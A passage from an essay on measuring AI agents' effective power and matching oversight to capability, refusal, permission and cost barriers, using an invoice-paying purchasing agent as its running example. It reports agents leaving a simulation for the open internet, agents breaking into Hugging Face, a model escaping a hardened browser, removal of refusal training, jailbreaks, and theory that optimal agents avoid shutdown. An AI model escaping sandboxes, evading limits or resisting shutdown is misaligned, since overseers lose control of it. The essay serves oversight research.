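The second and third factors are conditional, so evaluators need the share of *attempted* actions that are allowed, rather than the share of all actions that would be allowed if attempted. Multiplying rates from separate tests ignores this and can produce a large error.

In the earlier example of 100 payment tasks, the agent completed 60 with both refusals and the payment limit out of the way. Of those 60, refusals alone let through 25, and the payment limit alone let through 20. Multiplying the separate rates gives:

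$$0.60 \times \frac{25}{60} \times \frac{20}{60} \approx 0.083$$

That predicts about 8 completed tasks, but the ordinary agent completed 20. The two barriers mostly block the same tasks, because large payments tend to look suspicious. After the agent refuses the suspicious tasks, 20 of the remaining 25 fit within the limit, so the last fraction should be 20/25, which brings the chain to 0.20.

Separate rates still set some bounds. If *a*, *m* and *s* are the shares of one set of tasks that get past each barrier on its own, and a task succeeds only if it gets past all three, the share that succeeds must satisfy:

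$$\max(0,\; a+m+s-2) \;\le\; P(S) \;\le\; \min(a, m, s)$$

Three rates of 0.8 multiply to 0.51, but the true combined rate could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80. For three rates of 0.5, the product is 0.125 and the range is 0 to 0.5. An evaluator who has only the separate rates should report the range.

The bounds fail if one factor changes another, and an agent's skill can change its permissions. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) removed the automatic login from a simulated online shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them before it could do its work. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. The same model without the memory failed to log in, as did the smaller GPT-4o-mini. An evaluator who tested only one of the weaker agents would have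 estimated the chance of getting into the site at about zero and attributed this to the missing permission, even though a small improvement to the agent was enough to get in.

The purchasing agent might do the same to the clerk. Suppose the company installs a better model and updates only the skill factor, from 0.95 to 0.99. The estimate for changing bank details rises only from 0.0095 to 0.0099. But if the new model also writes more convincing requests and the clerk approves a quarter of them, the true figure is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.99, or about 0.05, which is five times the company's estimate. A larger budget can have a similar effect, since it gives an agent more time to look for a password or ask again.

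The safest approach is to run the whole chain at once, with the model, filters, permissions and budget the agent will have in use. This is slow for rare outcomes. If an outcome has a probability of 0.0095, evaluators need 314 independent runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They can save time by testing the stages separately, in order. First they record how often the agent attempts the change. Then they start new runs from the points where it attempted the change, using its own written requests, and count the approvals. OpenAI's test of how agents respond to a rejected command used a similar shortcut, starting each run just after the rejection.

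The chain also hides the fact that a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* models success on a task as depending on whether a propensity θ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$:

$$P(\text{success}) = K\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and *K* scales the peak to 1. One test question offers $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 or a 1 per cent chance of $500. The 50 per cent chance is worth the most on average, and a model can fail to choose it by being reckless or slightly too cautious. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula becomes the usual one for a capability, where more is never worse. Across six families of models, combining propensity with capability predicted success better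 than either alone. The researchers deliberately used easy questions, so the result may not hold for tasks near the limit of an agent's ability.

### Compliance multiplied by capability

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies two of the factors for real models whose weights anyone can download, to estimate how much danger refusal training holds back. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this ability between the released model and the same model with its safeguards removed.

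A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such set, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore estimate the quantity as a product:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} \approx \text{compliance rate} \times \text{accuracy}$$

The compliance rate comes from 1,111 open-ended harmful questions about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Another model judges whether each reply complied, but the researchers don't check whether the reply was correct. The accuracy comes from nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions that test related knowledge. The researchers count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so they get an answer even from a model that would have refused.

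The table gives the biology results for the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with the products calculated from the published rates. "Retrained" means the researchers trained the model further to remove its refusals. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Compliance, released | Product, released | Product, retrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 2% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
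| Llama 3B | 3% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 0% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 18% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 405B | 3% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 74% | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 75% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 7B | 43% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 20% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 21% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The gap generally widens with model size, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, though not at every step. Tests of the released Llama models would not have shown this trend, because the product stays close to zero for four of the five. The retrained column is the better guide to what a determined user could get from a model that anyone can modify.

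The scores of the small Qwen models show a problem with the product. As released, the 1.5B model scores 0.50 and the 72B model 0.18, because the smaller one rarely refuses. It also knows much less, but the multiple-choice format hides some of that difference. With four options, a model that knew nothing and never refused would still score 0.25 by guessing, which overstates how dangerous it is.

The researchers acknowledge that the two rates come from different questions. If a model is worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones, the product overestimates its effective capability. The product could also underestimate it if the model mostly refused questions it couldn't have answered anyway.

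The retraining also affected the quality of the models' answers. Llama 8B's multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 73 per cent, but the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 93 to 70 per cent. For the 405B model, quality fell only from 97 to 92 per cent. A second technique for removing refusals, which needed no training, left quality almost unchanged in most models. So the loss of skill depends on the method used to remove refusals, and it doesn't show up in the accuracy score that goes into the product.

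The product leaves out permissions and costs. That matters little for a chatbot's answers, but for an agent it omits half the barriers.

### A profile instead of a score

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FUSE* that evaluators shouldn't reduce dangerous capability to one number. They tested 12 commercial models on three stages of misuse in chemistry and biology by someone with general scientific literacy but no specialist training or laboratory.

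The first stage is knowledge, which they estimate from 3,773 multiple-choice questions, allowing for how hard each one is. The second is defence. Another model plays a user who presses for harmful help over five rounds, in 298 scenarios, and a judge model scores how well the tested model holds out, from 0 to 100. The third is harm, based on 200 separate queries. It consists of two numbers: the share of queries that got no usable answer, *RR*, and the severity of the answers that did come back, $H_{\text{cond}}$, again from 0 to 100. Their product is the expected harm:

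$$EH = (1 - RR)\times H_{\text{cond}}$$

The table shows half of the models. Knowledge is the average of the biology and chemistry estimates, on a scale where zero is the average of all 12 models.

| Model | Knowledge | Defence | No answer | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −3.07 | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.63 | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
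| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 60.2 | 1.0% | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.14 | 89.9 | 14.0% | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.37 | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.40 | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 | 64.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same expected harm, although GPT-3.5-Turbo answered everything with milder content, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld about a tenth of its answers but wrote more severe ones. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 score about the same on knowledge, but their defence scores differ by almost 30 points. The correlations between knowledge, defence and severity ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, which is too weak to use one measure in place of another. These correlations are also uncertain because they come from only 12 models.

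Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also have nearly equal expected harm, but different parts of the system limit it. Most of GPT-5.5's missing answers were explicit refusals. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 1 per cent of the queries and returned nothing on 17 per cent. Jin and colleagues attribute the empty responses to a filter between the model and the user. If both models had answered the queries that got empty responses as they did the rest, expected harm would rise to 77.2 for Opus 4.8 but only to 66.3 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8's low score therefore seems to be due mostly to the filter.

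The ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute scores. Three specialists scored 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The judge model ranked the items roughly as the specialists did (correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm), but its scores were 23.8 points higher on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm. The first error makes models look safer, while the second makes their answers look worse. The gap on defence was largest, at 40 points, for conversations the judge had classed as unsafe. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

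Their main argument against a single score is that the parts have different units, so adding a knowledge estimate, a rubric score and a proportion would be meaningless. This is convincing for sums of unlike scores but not for the chain, because every factor in the chain is a probability and the result is the probability of one stated event. Their point that opposite routes can lead to the same score does apply to the chain. A result of 0.01 could come from an agent that rarely tries or from one that always tries and rarely gets approval. An overseer would treat the two differently, so it makes sense to report the factors along with the result.

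The profile covers skill, refusals and filters, but not permissions or cost. In the main study, the models only wrote text. In a small cybersecurity trial, three older models had tools in a sealed environment. All three answered at least 98.7 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, but their defence scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2.

### Power as the average over many goals

The chain needs a list of actions, and the list for a real agent has no obvious end. Several researchers have tried to measure power without listing particular actions.

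Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A goal is a reward function *R*, which gives each state a number of points. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most that any way of acting could collect on average from state *s* onwards, when each step of delay multiplies the points by a discount factor γ below 1. POWER (they write it in capitals) averages this over many reward functions:

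$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The measure subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the purchasing agent can move in one step to any of *k* final situations, and the reward for each is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the best situation, so its POWER is the average of the highest of *k* random numbers, which is $k/(k+1)$. If the bank is disconnected and the only possible final situation is an unpaid invoice, the agent's POWER is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 with two final situations and 0.91 with ten, as each additional situation adds less than the one before.

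Turner and colleagues use this to prove that, in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose going left leads to one set of outcomes, and going right leads to a copy of that set plus some extra outcomes. Swapping the rewards of matching outcomes turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Other reward functions favour right because of the extra outcomes, so more favour right than left. Being shut down usually leaves an agent with few options, so most goals would give an ideal agent a reason to avoid it.

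The result depends on how one weights the goals. If the only goal considered is to be shut down, the shut-down state has the most POWER. The theorem also concerns agents that act optimally, and Turner and colleagues mostly leave trained systems to later work.

For the purchasing agent, POWER would reflect permissions and costs, provided the description of the world included the bank's limit and the agent's money. It ignores the agent's refusals and assumes perfect skill, so it is a poor estimate of what today's agent will do, but a sensible estimate of what a much more skilled agent could do with the same access.

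Having power also differs from seeking it. *SysAdmin* (2026) tests for power-seeking by putting a model in charge of a computer system. It defines the minimum resources and permissions each task requires, and looks for models that take more. The purchasing agent already has power through its indirect access to payroll, and would still have that power if it scored low on power-seeking.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a more practical indicator for agents that do AI research, which would track the resources they may use without human approval, above all computing power for experiments. More computing power lets an agent run more and larger experiments, and more helper agents. Companies could presumably calculate the indicator from their own records, without modelling every state of the world. It combines permissions with resource costs but does not measure capability, and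 a skilled agent can do far more than a clumsy one with the same allowance.

### Empowerment

Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, has no goals in it at all. It asks how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens later. The technical term for this is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action *a* reduces our uncertainty about the later state $s'$. Empowerment is the highest value the agent could reach by varying its actions:

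$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\pi}\, I_\pi(a; s')$$

Here π is a rule for choosing actions. If eight actions reliably lead to eight different states, empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the choice of action has no effect on the resulting state, as when all eight lead to the same one, empowerment is zero.

Song and colleagues adapted the idea to language-model agents. They drop the maximum and use the agent's own behaviour, looking at a state $s_*$ a random number of steps ahead:

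$$I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)}\right]$$

The average over the states the agent visits is its effective empowerment. A lack of skill, a refusal, a missing permission or a short budget can each lower this figure by narrowing what the agent does or what its actions lead to, but the figure doesn't show which barrier was responsible. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero, even if that action is the right one. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, which made their behavior vary.

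Calculating these probabilities by counting works in simple games but fails with text, because different sentences can describe the same state. A program that counts exact sentences would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different places. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, first converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It then trains two scoring functions to distinguish the observation that came later in a run from observations drawn at random from other runs. One function uses only the current observation to do this, and the other also uses the action. The average difference between their scores estimates how much information the action adds about the later observation.

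They checked this in two text games, moving around a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When they reworded the descriptions at random, counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the grid game, compared with 0.05 for EELMA. Telling an agent not to reason step by step cut its empowerment in the same game from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, and its rewards fell too.

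The next tests used simulated websites and customer service. Song and colleagues compared empowerment with the agents' average reward, which gives less credit for slower successes. On three of four websites the correlation was 0.83 to 0.94, though with only four models. On the fourth, a shop, the relationship was flat. Agents there could easily find the right pages but had trouble reasoning about prices, so their reasoning limited their reward, rather than their control over the site. Across all four websites combined, the correlation was 0.39.

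In customer service for an airline, larger models had more empowerment and did better. For a retailer, where the three models passed only 3 to 7 per cent of the tasks, smaller models had more empowerment. The smallest models invented many kinds of invalid commands and got many different error messages. EELMA counted this as influence over the environment, so a high score can result from varied mistakes.

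The model Qwen2.5-32B scored high on a simulated copy of Reddit while failing most of its tasks. In 40 per cent of its runs, it left the simulation for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues consider the score inflated because visiting these sites didn't help with the task. But the score is arguably accurate as evidence of effective power, because the agent could reach the open internet. A test of task success would have recorded only a failure.

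The login experiment best shows the measure's usefulness. Typing a valid username or password scored 0.27 bits on average, and invalid attempts scored −0.09. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign reflects estimation error.) EELMA was not programmed to treat passwords as important, so a monitor built on it might flag when an agent gains access to something important without needing a list of such events. The models in these experiments are now old, and the correlations may not hold for current ones.

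### Counting reachable goals

Heitzig and Potham wanted to measure human power because they hope to build AI systems that preserve it, and such systems need a way to detect when they are reducing it. They proposed one measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived a revised version from explicit axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

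A goal here is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each goal *g*, they take the probability $C_g$ that the person would attain it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. A person's power in bits is:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The sum is an effective number of attainable goals. Somebody who is sure of attaining whichever of eight goals they choose has 3 bits of power. Heitzig and Potham set the exponent ζ at 2, which gives extra weight to reliability. Two certain goals add 2 to the sum, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each add only 1 (4 × 0.5²).

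Unlike POWER, this measure allows for people's mistakes. If a person chooses imperfectly from a menu, each added option makes a wrong choice more likely. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the best menu size is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, where β describes how reliably the person chooses. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, that is about 19 options. The same may be true of an agent choosing from hundreds of tools.

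Heitzig and Potham didn't design the measure for AI agents, but it extends to them easily. If we take $C_g$ from the chain, it reflects all four barriers at once. Leaving out the discount for delay, the three actions in the purchasing example give this effective number of goals when the clerk still checks changes to bank details and the forecasting budget is $50:

$$0.94^2 + 0.0095^2 + 0.10^2 \approx 0.89$$

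Setting approval to "always" raises the total to 0.93. Raising the forecasting budget to $1,000 instead raises it to 1.24. By this count, the larger budget adds about ten times as much power as free access to suppliers' bank details.

### What a count of options leaves out

The count gives that answer because every goal has the same weight. Heitzig and Potham chose this deliberately. Their neutrality axiom requires power to depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, because a system that protects people's freedom shouldn't have to guess or judge what they want. Someone overseeing an agent, however, needs to weigh outcomes differently, because one may be trivial and another ruinous.

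Empowerment has the same limitation, since it counts a change to a supplier's account number the same as any other change of state. In an example from Song and colleagues, a job seeker negotiating a salary may be better off with one strong offer than with several poor ones. POWER attaches values to states, but averaging over many reward functions tends to cancel them out.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could replace the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely a person is to hold each goal. That would help an assistant that is trying to be useful. For oversight, the better weight is the loss $L_i$ if outcome *i* happens. With $p_i$ as its probability from the chain, the expected loss is:

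$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

A changed account number could send up to $400,000 a day to a fraudster. If the company notices after one day, the expected loss from each request to change the details is up to $3,800 while the clerk is checking, and up to $76,000 once approval is set to "always". A failed attempt at the forecasting system wastes at most its budget, and raising that budget to $1,000 increases the expected waste from $45 to $400. Ranking by expected loss reverses the order given by the count and is much closer to how a finance director would see it.

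To calculate expected loss, somebody has to list the outcomes and put a dollar value on each, and the $400,000 is a guess about how quickly the company would notice. Expected loss can also give a near-certain small loss the same weight as an unlikely disaster, so a company that couldn't survive the disaster should look at the probability and the loss in each term separately. The list will also be incomplete. If the agent's empowerment jumps where there is no listed outcome, as it did when Song and colleagues' agent typed the right password, the company has probably left something off the list.

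## How oversight should respond to each barrier

Oversight has to suit the barrier that is holding the agent back and the way that barrier is likely to fail. If somebody at the company raises the purchasing agent's payment limit by mistake, a clerk can lower it again in a minute. But if a new model turns out to be good at forging delivery notes, nobody can remove that skill, so the company can only stop using the model or take away the tools it would need.

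### How each barrier gives way

A capability limit usually disappears because someone outside the company has made an improvement, such as a new model or a better way to prompt the old one. Redwood Research therefore recommends repeating evaluations as such methods improve. The company can't run a full evaluation every month, but it can keep a set of test orders and rerun them whenever the model, tools or instructions change.

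The cost barrier tends to weaken gradually, so anyone who tracks prices should get some notice. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends spend caps, rate limits or a maximum cost per task, mainly to prevent runaway bills. A cap also restricts what somebody can attempt with a hijacked agent, but it doesn't affect a fraudster who rents a model with his own money.

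*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) discusses several ways refusals can fail, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards), services that let customers fine-tune a developer's model, and theft of the weights. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can often block it with a new filter, but it can't recall stolen weights.

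Permissions fail when people grant too much or when an agent finds a way around a limit. The World Economic Forum recommends technical enforcement, authorizations that expire, a log of what the agent does and a new review after every material change. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. That advice concerns training, but it also applies to the purchasing agent, because a log the agent could edit would be poor evidence of what it did.

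Logs and alerts have to be quick enough for the harm in question. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring raises a concern. An alert within that time might help stop a long intrusion, but it would come too late to stop a bank transfer that takes a few seconds.

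In the table, a dagger (†) marks an inference. The sources discussed so far recommend or report the other entries.

| Barrier | How it gives way | What warns of it | Who can restore it | What oversight should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | New models, tools or elicitation methods | Success on easier parts of the task† | Nobody, though the company can stop using the model† | Retest after each of these changes |
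| Resource cost | Lower prices or better agent software | Falling cost per success† | The company, for its own agent only† | Cap spending; track prices and what an attacker could afford† |
| Refusal or filter | Jailbreaks, fine-tuning or stolen weights | More blocked requests from one account† | The developer, unless somebody has copied the weights† | Test the deployed system, and the model without safeguards; protect the weights |
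| Permission | People grant too much, or the agent gets round a limit | Unusual tool use; requests for more access† | Whoever controls the account, though not for actions already taken† | Enforce limits, keep logs, set expiry dates and review every change |

Permissions are the only barrier that is mostly in the company's own hands, which is a practical reason to start with them.

### Apollo's case for acting on the surroundings

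Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, make a similar argument about a much larger danger, loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They concentrate on events serious enough to matter for national security, up to human extinction, and leave out failures that are easy to contain, such as an agent buying something without permission.

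They accept that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but they don't think policymakers can use one yet. Researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control (for instance, whether a system would have to copy itself), which lesser skills make up those capabilities, and how much of each would be dangerous. Companies' thresholds also measure different things. Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress over historical rates. Thresholds for single capabilities also miss combinations, such as moderate skill at both hacking and deception.

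Stix and colleagues therefore propose acting on three things outside the model: its deployment context, affordances and permissions.

The deployment context is the combination of a use and a place. A military agent that transcribes old archives poses different risks from one that helps select targets. An overseer first decides whether the context is high-stakes, meaning a malfunction would do severe harm and could spread before people could react. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development as high-stakes. The overseer then looks for ways a failure could cascade into connected systems. The overseer would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

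For each affordance, the overseer asks whether the task needs it, then lists every action it would make possible and the harm each could do. The purchasing agent needs its bank connection, for example, but not the right to edit suppliers' bank details. If the agent has to keep an affordance, the overseer narrows its use by cutting permissions to the minimum the task requires, and weighs the benefit of any further permission against the loss of human oversight. When reviewing both affordances and permissions, the overseer also considers whether a more advanced agent might persuade poorly informed people to grant it more of either. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating this review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

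Much of this works without a precise measure of the agent's skill, which is its main advantage. If the agent can't reach the payroll system, the company doesn't need to know how well the agent could disguise a fraudulent salary payment.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions make agents less useful, so companies and governments will have growing incentives to loosen them. They also acknowledge that more advanced systems may persuade people to lift the restrictions, or find a way round them.

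I think the second weakness is the stronger objection, because it brings back the question of how capable the agent is, which the framework was meant to avoid. Whether a limit holds depends on the agent's skill, as with the login page in Song and colleagues' experiment. Changing an agent's surroundings reduces the need for capability tests, but the company still can't judge whether its payment limit is adequate without some idea of what its agent could do to evade it.

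### Capability thresholds and Astra's staged access

The main alternative is to tie safeguards to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. One example is Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development.

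In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and it tightened its controls before reaching a final judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. OpenAI also paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

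OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but it may have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown ones. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser.

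OpenAI responded by giving people different levels of access to the same model. Most users would get Astra without its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the small group with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the organisations. A programme called Daybreak Blue would later extend access to more people doing defensive work. As with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, a user's effective power depends partly on whether the developer trusts them.

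Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and filters and monitoring should stop some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards together reduced the risk enough for release. But a critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough, and also found the High threshold for cybersecurity vague. An outsider can't tell from the 91.5 per cent figure alone whether 85 per cent would have been too low.

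A more serious objection is that a threshold can leave dangerous situations below it unguarded. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on another unreleased model. OpenAI had not designated any model Critical before Astra. It believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the agents had enough skill to do serious damage, and the internal test lacked the safeguards to prevent it. Apollo's questions about affordances and permissions would have been worth asking whatever the model's rating.

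Thresholds do give a company a reason to stop before anything goes wrong, when stopping is expensive and nobody outside is demanding it. When OpenAI suspected that Astra might be at Critical, it paused work within days. Many of the controls it then applied, such as limits on networks and tools, were the kind Apollo recommends. The two approaches work reasonably well together, since an overseer can use a capability test to decide when to tighten the limits and a review of the surroundings to decide which ones. For example, the purchasing company might decide in advance to remove access to document-editing software from any model that passes its forgery test.

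OpenAI seems to be moving towards such a combination. Axios reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI knows least about whether a model will behave as intended, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls built into the product, so the safeguards depend on both where the model is working and what it can do.

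### Reporting results before and after safeguards

A regulator who learns that a model gave no dangerous help in a test needs to know whether the model lacked the skill or refused. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report two sets of results, one for the model with no safeguards and one for the version people will use. They describe four possible combinations:

| | Refuses reliably | Often complies |
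|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe for now, but needs better refusals before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe on the developer's servers, with the weights secured | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Testing only the safeguarded model can't distinguish the two cells on the left, although publishing the weights would be reasonable in one case and reckless in the other. Testing only the model without safeguards can't distinguish the two cells in the bottom row. Either test may also understate the danger, because evaluators can miss a skill and attackers keep inventing jailbreaks.

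When Bowen and colleagues reviewed companies' reports in early 2025, they found few that gave results both with and without safeguards. Google reported only on the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. Meta summarised its weapons evaluations of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without saying which version it had tested. OpenAI's report on its o1 model did compare the two versions. Some later practice is better. Anthropic, for example, tested Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 separately.

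Bowen and colleagues want companies to use standard methods to test models before and after safeguards are applied, and to give the results to approved government bodies. The public would learn at least whether a model had crossed each threshold. This seems a reasonable way to protect sensitive details, but it leaves outside researchers little to check.

The proposal needs to be extended somewhat for agents, because the effect of removing refusals depends on the other barriers. In the earlier example of 100 payment tasks, removing refusals made a difference only once the payment limit was higher, so a report on the agent under the normal limit would suggest that refusals had no effect. A useful report would state the agent's permissions and budget, and include a comparison with both set generously.

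### Writing down what an agent may do

The World Economic Forum's main proposal is an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a regularly updated document that authorizes one agent to do one job. A company that also wanted its purchasing agent to handle travel claims would need a second profile. Each profile covers the agent's identity and purpose, its working context, its authority, the controls that enforce that authority, test evidence, a record of incidents and changes, and the sign-offs and their renewal date.

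The most useful part is probably the list of consequential events, meaning actions with significant financial, legal, safety or similar effects. Each entry records why the action matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check applies, who approves it and who settles difficult cases. For changes to a supplier's bank details, the entry might record that the company may never recover a misdirected payment, that the software must hold the change until a clerk approves it, and that doubtful cases go to the finance director.

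An agent starts with narrow authority and gains more only after meeting conditions that the company set beforehand. A new tool or a wider scope requires new evidence and new approvals. The playbook also has a rule for agents that call on other agents. The agent that receives the job may use only the permissions both of them hold:

$$A_{\text{effective}} = A_{\text{caller}} \cap A_{\text{called}}$$

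Suppose the purchasing agent may not change salaries but can send jobs to a personnel agent that may. Under this rule, the personnel agent must reject any salary change that comes from the purchasing agent. The rule stops agents from using another agent's permissions to get around their own limits, but it doesn't prevent every harm that agents can cause together. The World Economic Forum warns that a group of agents can break a policy even if each one has passed its own checks, which fits Wang's point about testing agents one at a time.

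The playbook draws on working groups, workshops and interviews, so it is better evidence of what practitioners consider sensible than of whether such profiles prevent incidents.

A company filling in a profile still has to identify the risks, and *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) offers a method for doing so. Khoo and Foo work for GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The framework is based on capabilities, meaning the actions a system can take on its own with the tools and resources it has, such as running code or making payments. This meaning is closer to effective power than to skill.

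Risks are grouped by action because many search tools do the same thing, while a single connection to GitHub allows many different actions. Rules written for each tool would soon be out of date. An organisation builds its list of risks by combining a source of risk, a way of failing and a resulting harm. The source may be a part of the agent, the design of the system or one of its capabilities. The failure may come from the agent, from outside manipulation or from a faulty tool. For example, the purchasing agent can make payments, so an instruction hidden in an invoice could manipulate it into fraud, or it could pay an invoice twice through its own error.

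Each risk comes with recommended controls at three levels of importance, and those at the highest level are mandatory. Khoo and colleagues want stricter controls for systems with more capabilities, particularly when those capabilities have a large impact. Impact should carry more weight than the number of capabilities. An agent that can only send money may be far more dangerous than one that can search the web, transcribe speech and draw pictures.

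### How much to leave to the agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, classifies agents by what is left for the user to do. The examples in the last column apply its scale to the purchasing agent.

| Level | User's role | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Handles the invoices and asks the agent for help |
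| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice while the agent plans and does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

The essay's central claim is that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very skilled agent can work at level 1, and a simple one can run unattended on a narrow job. To make the choice visible to others, the essay proposes autonomy certificates. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed.

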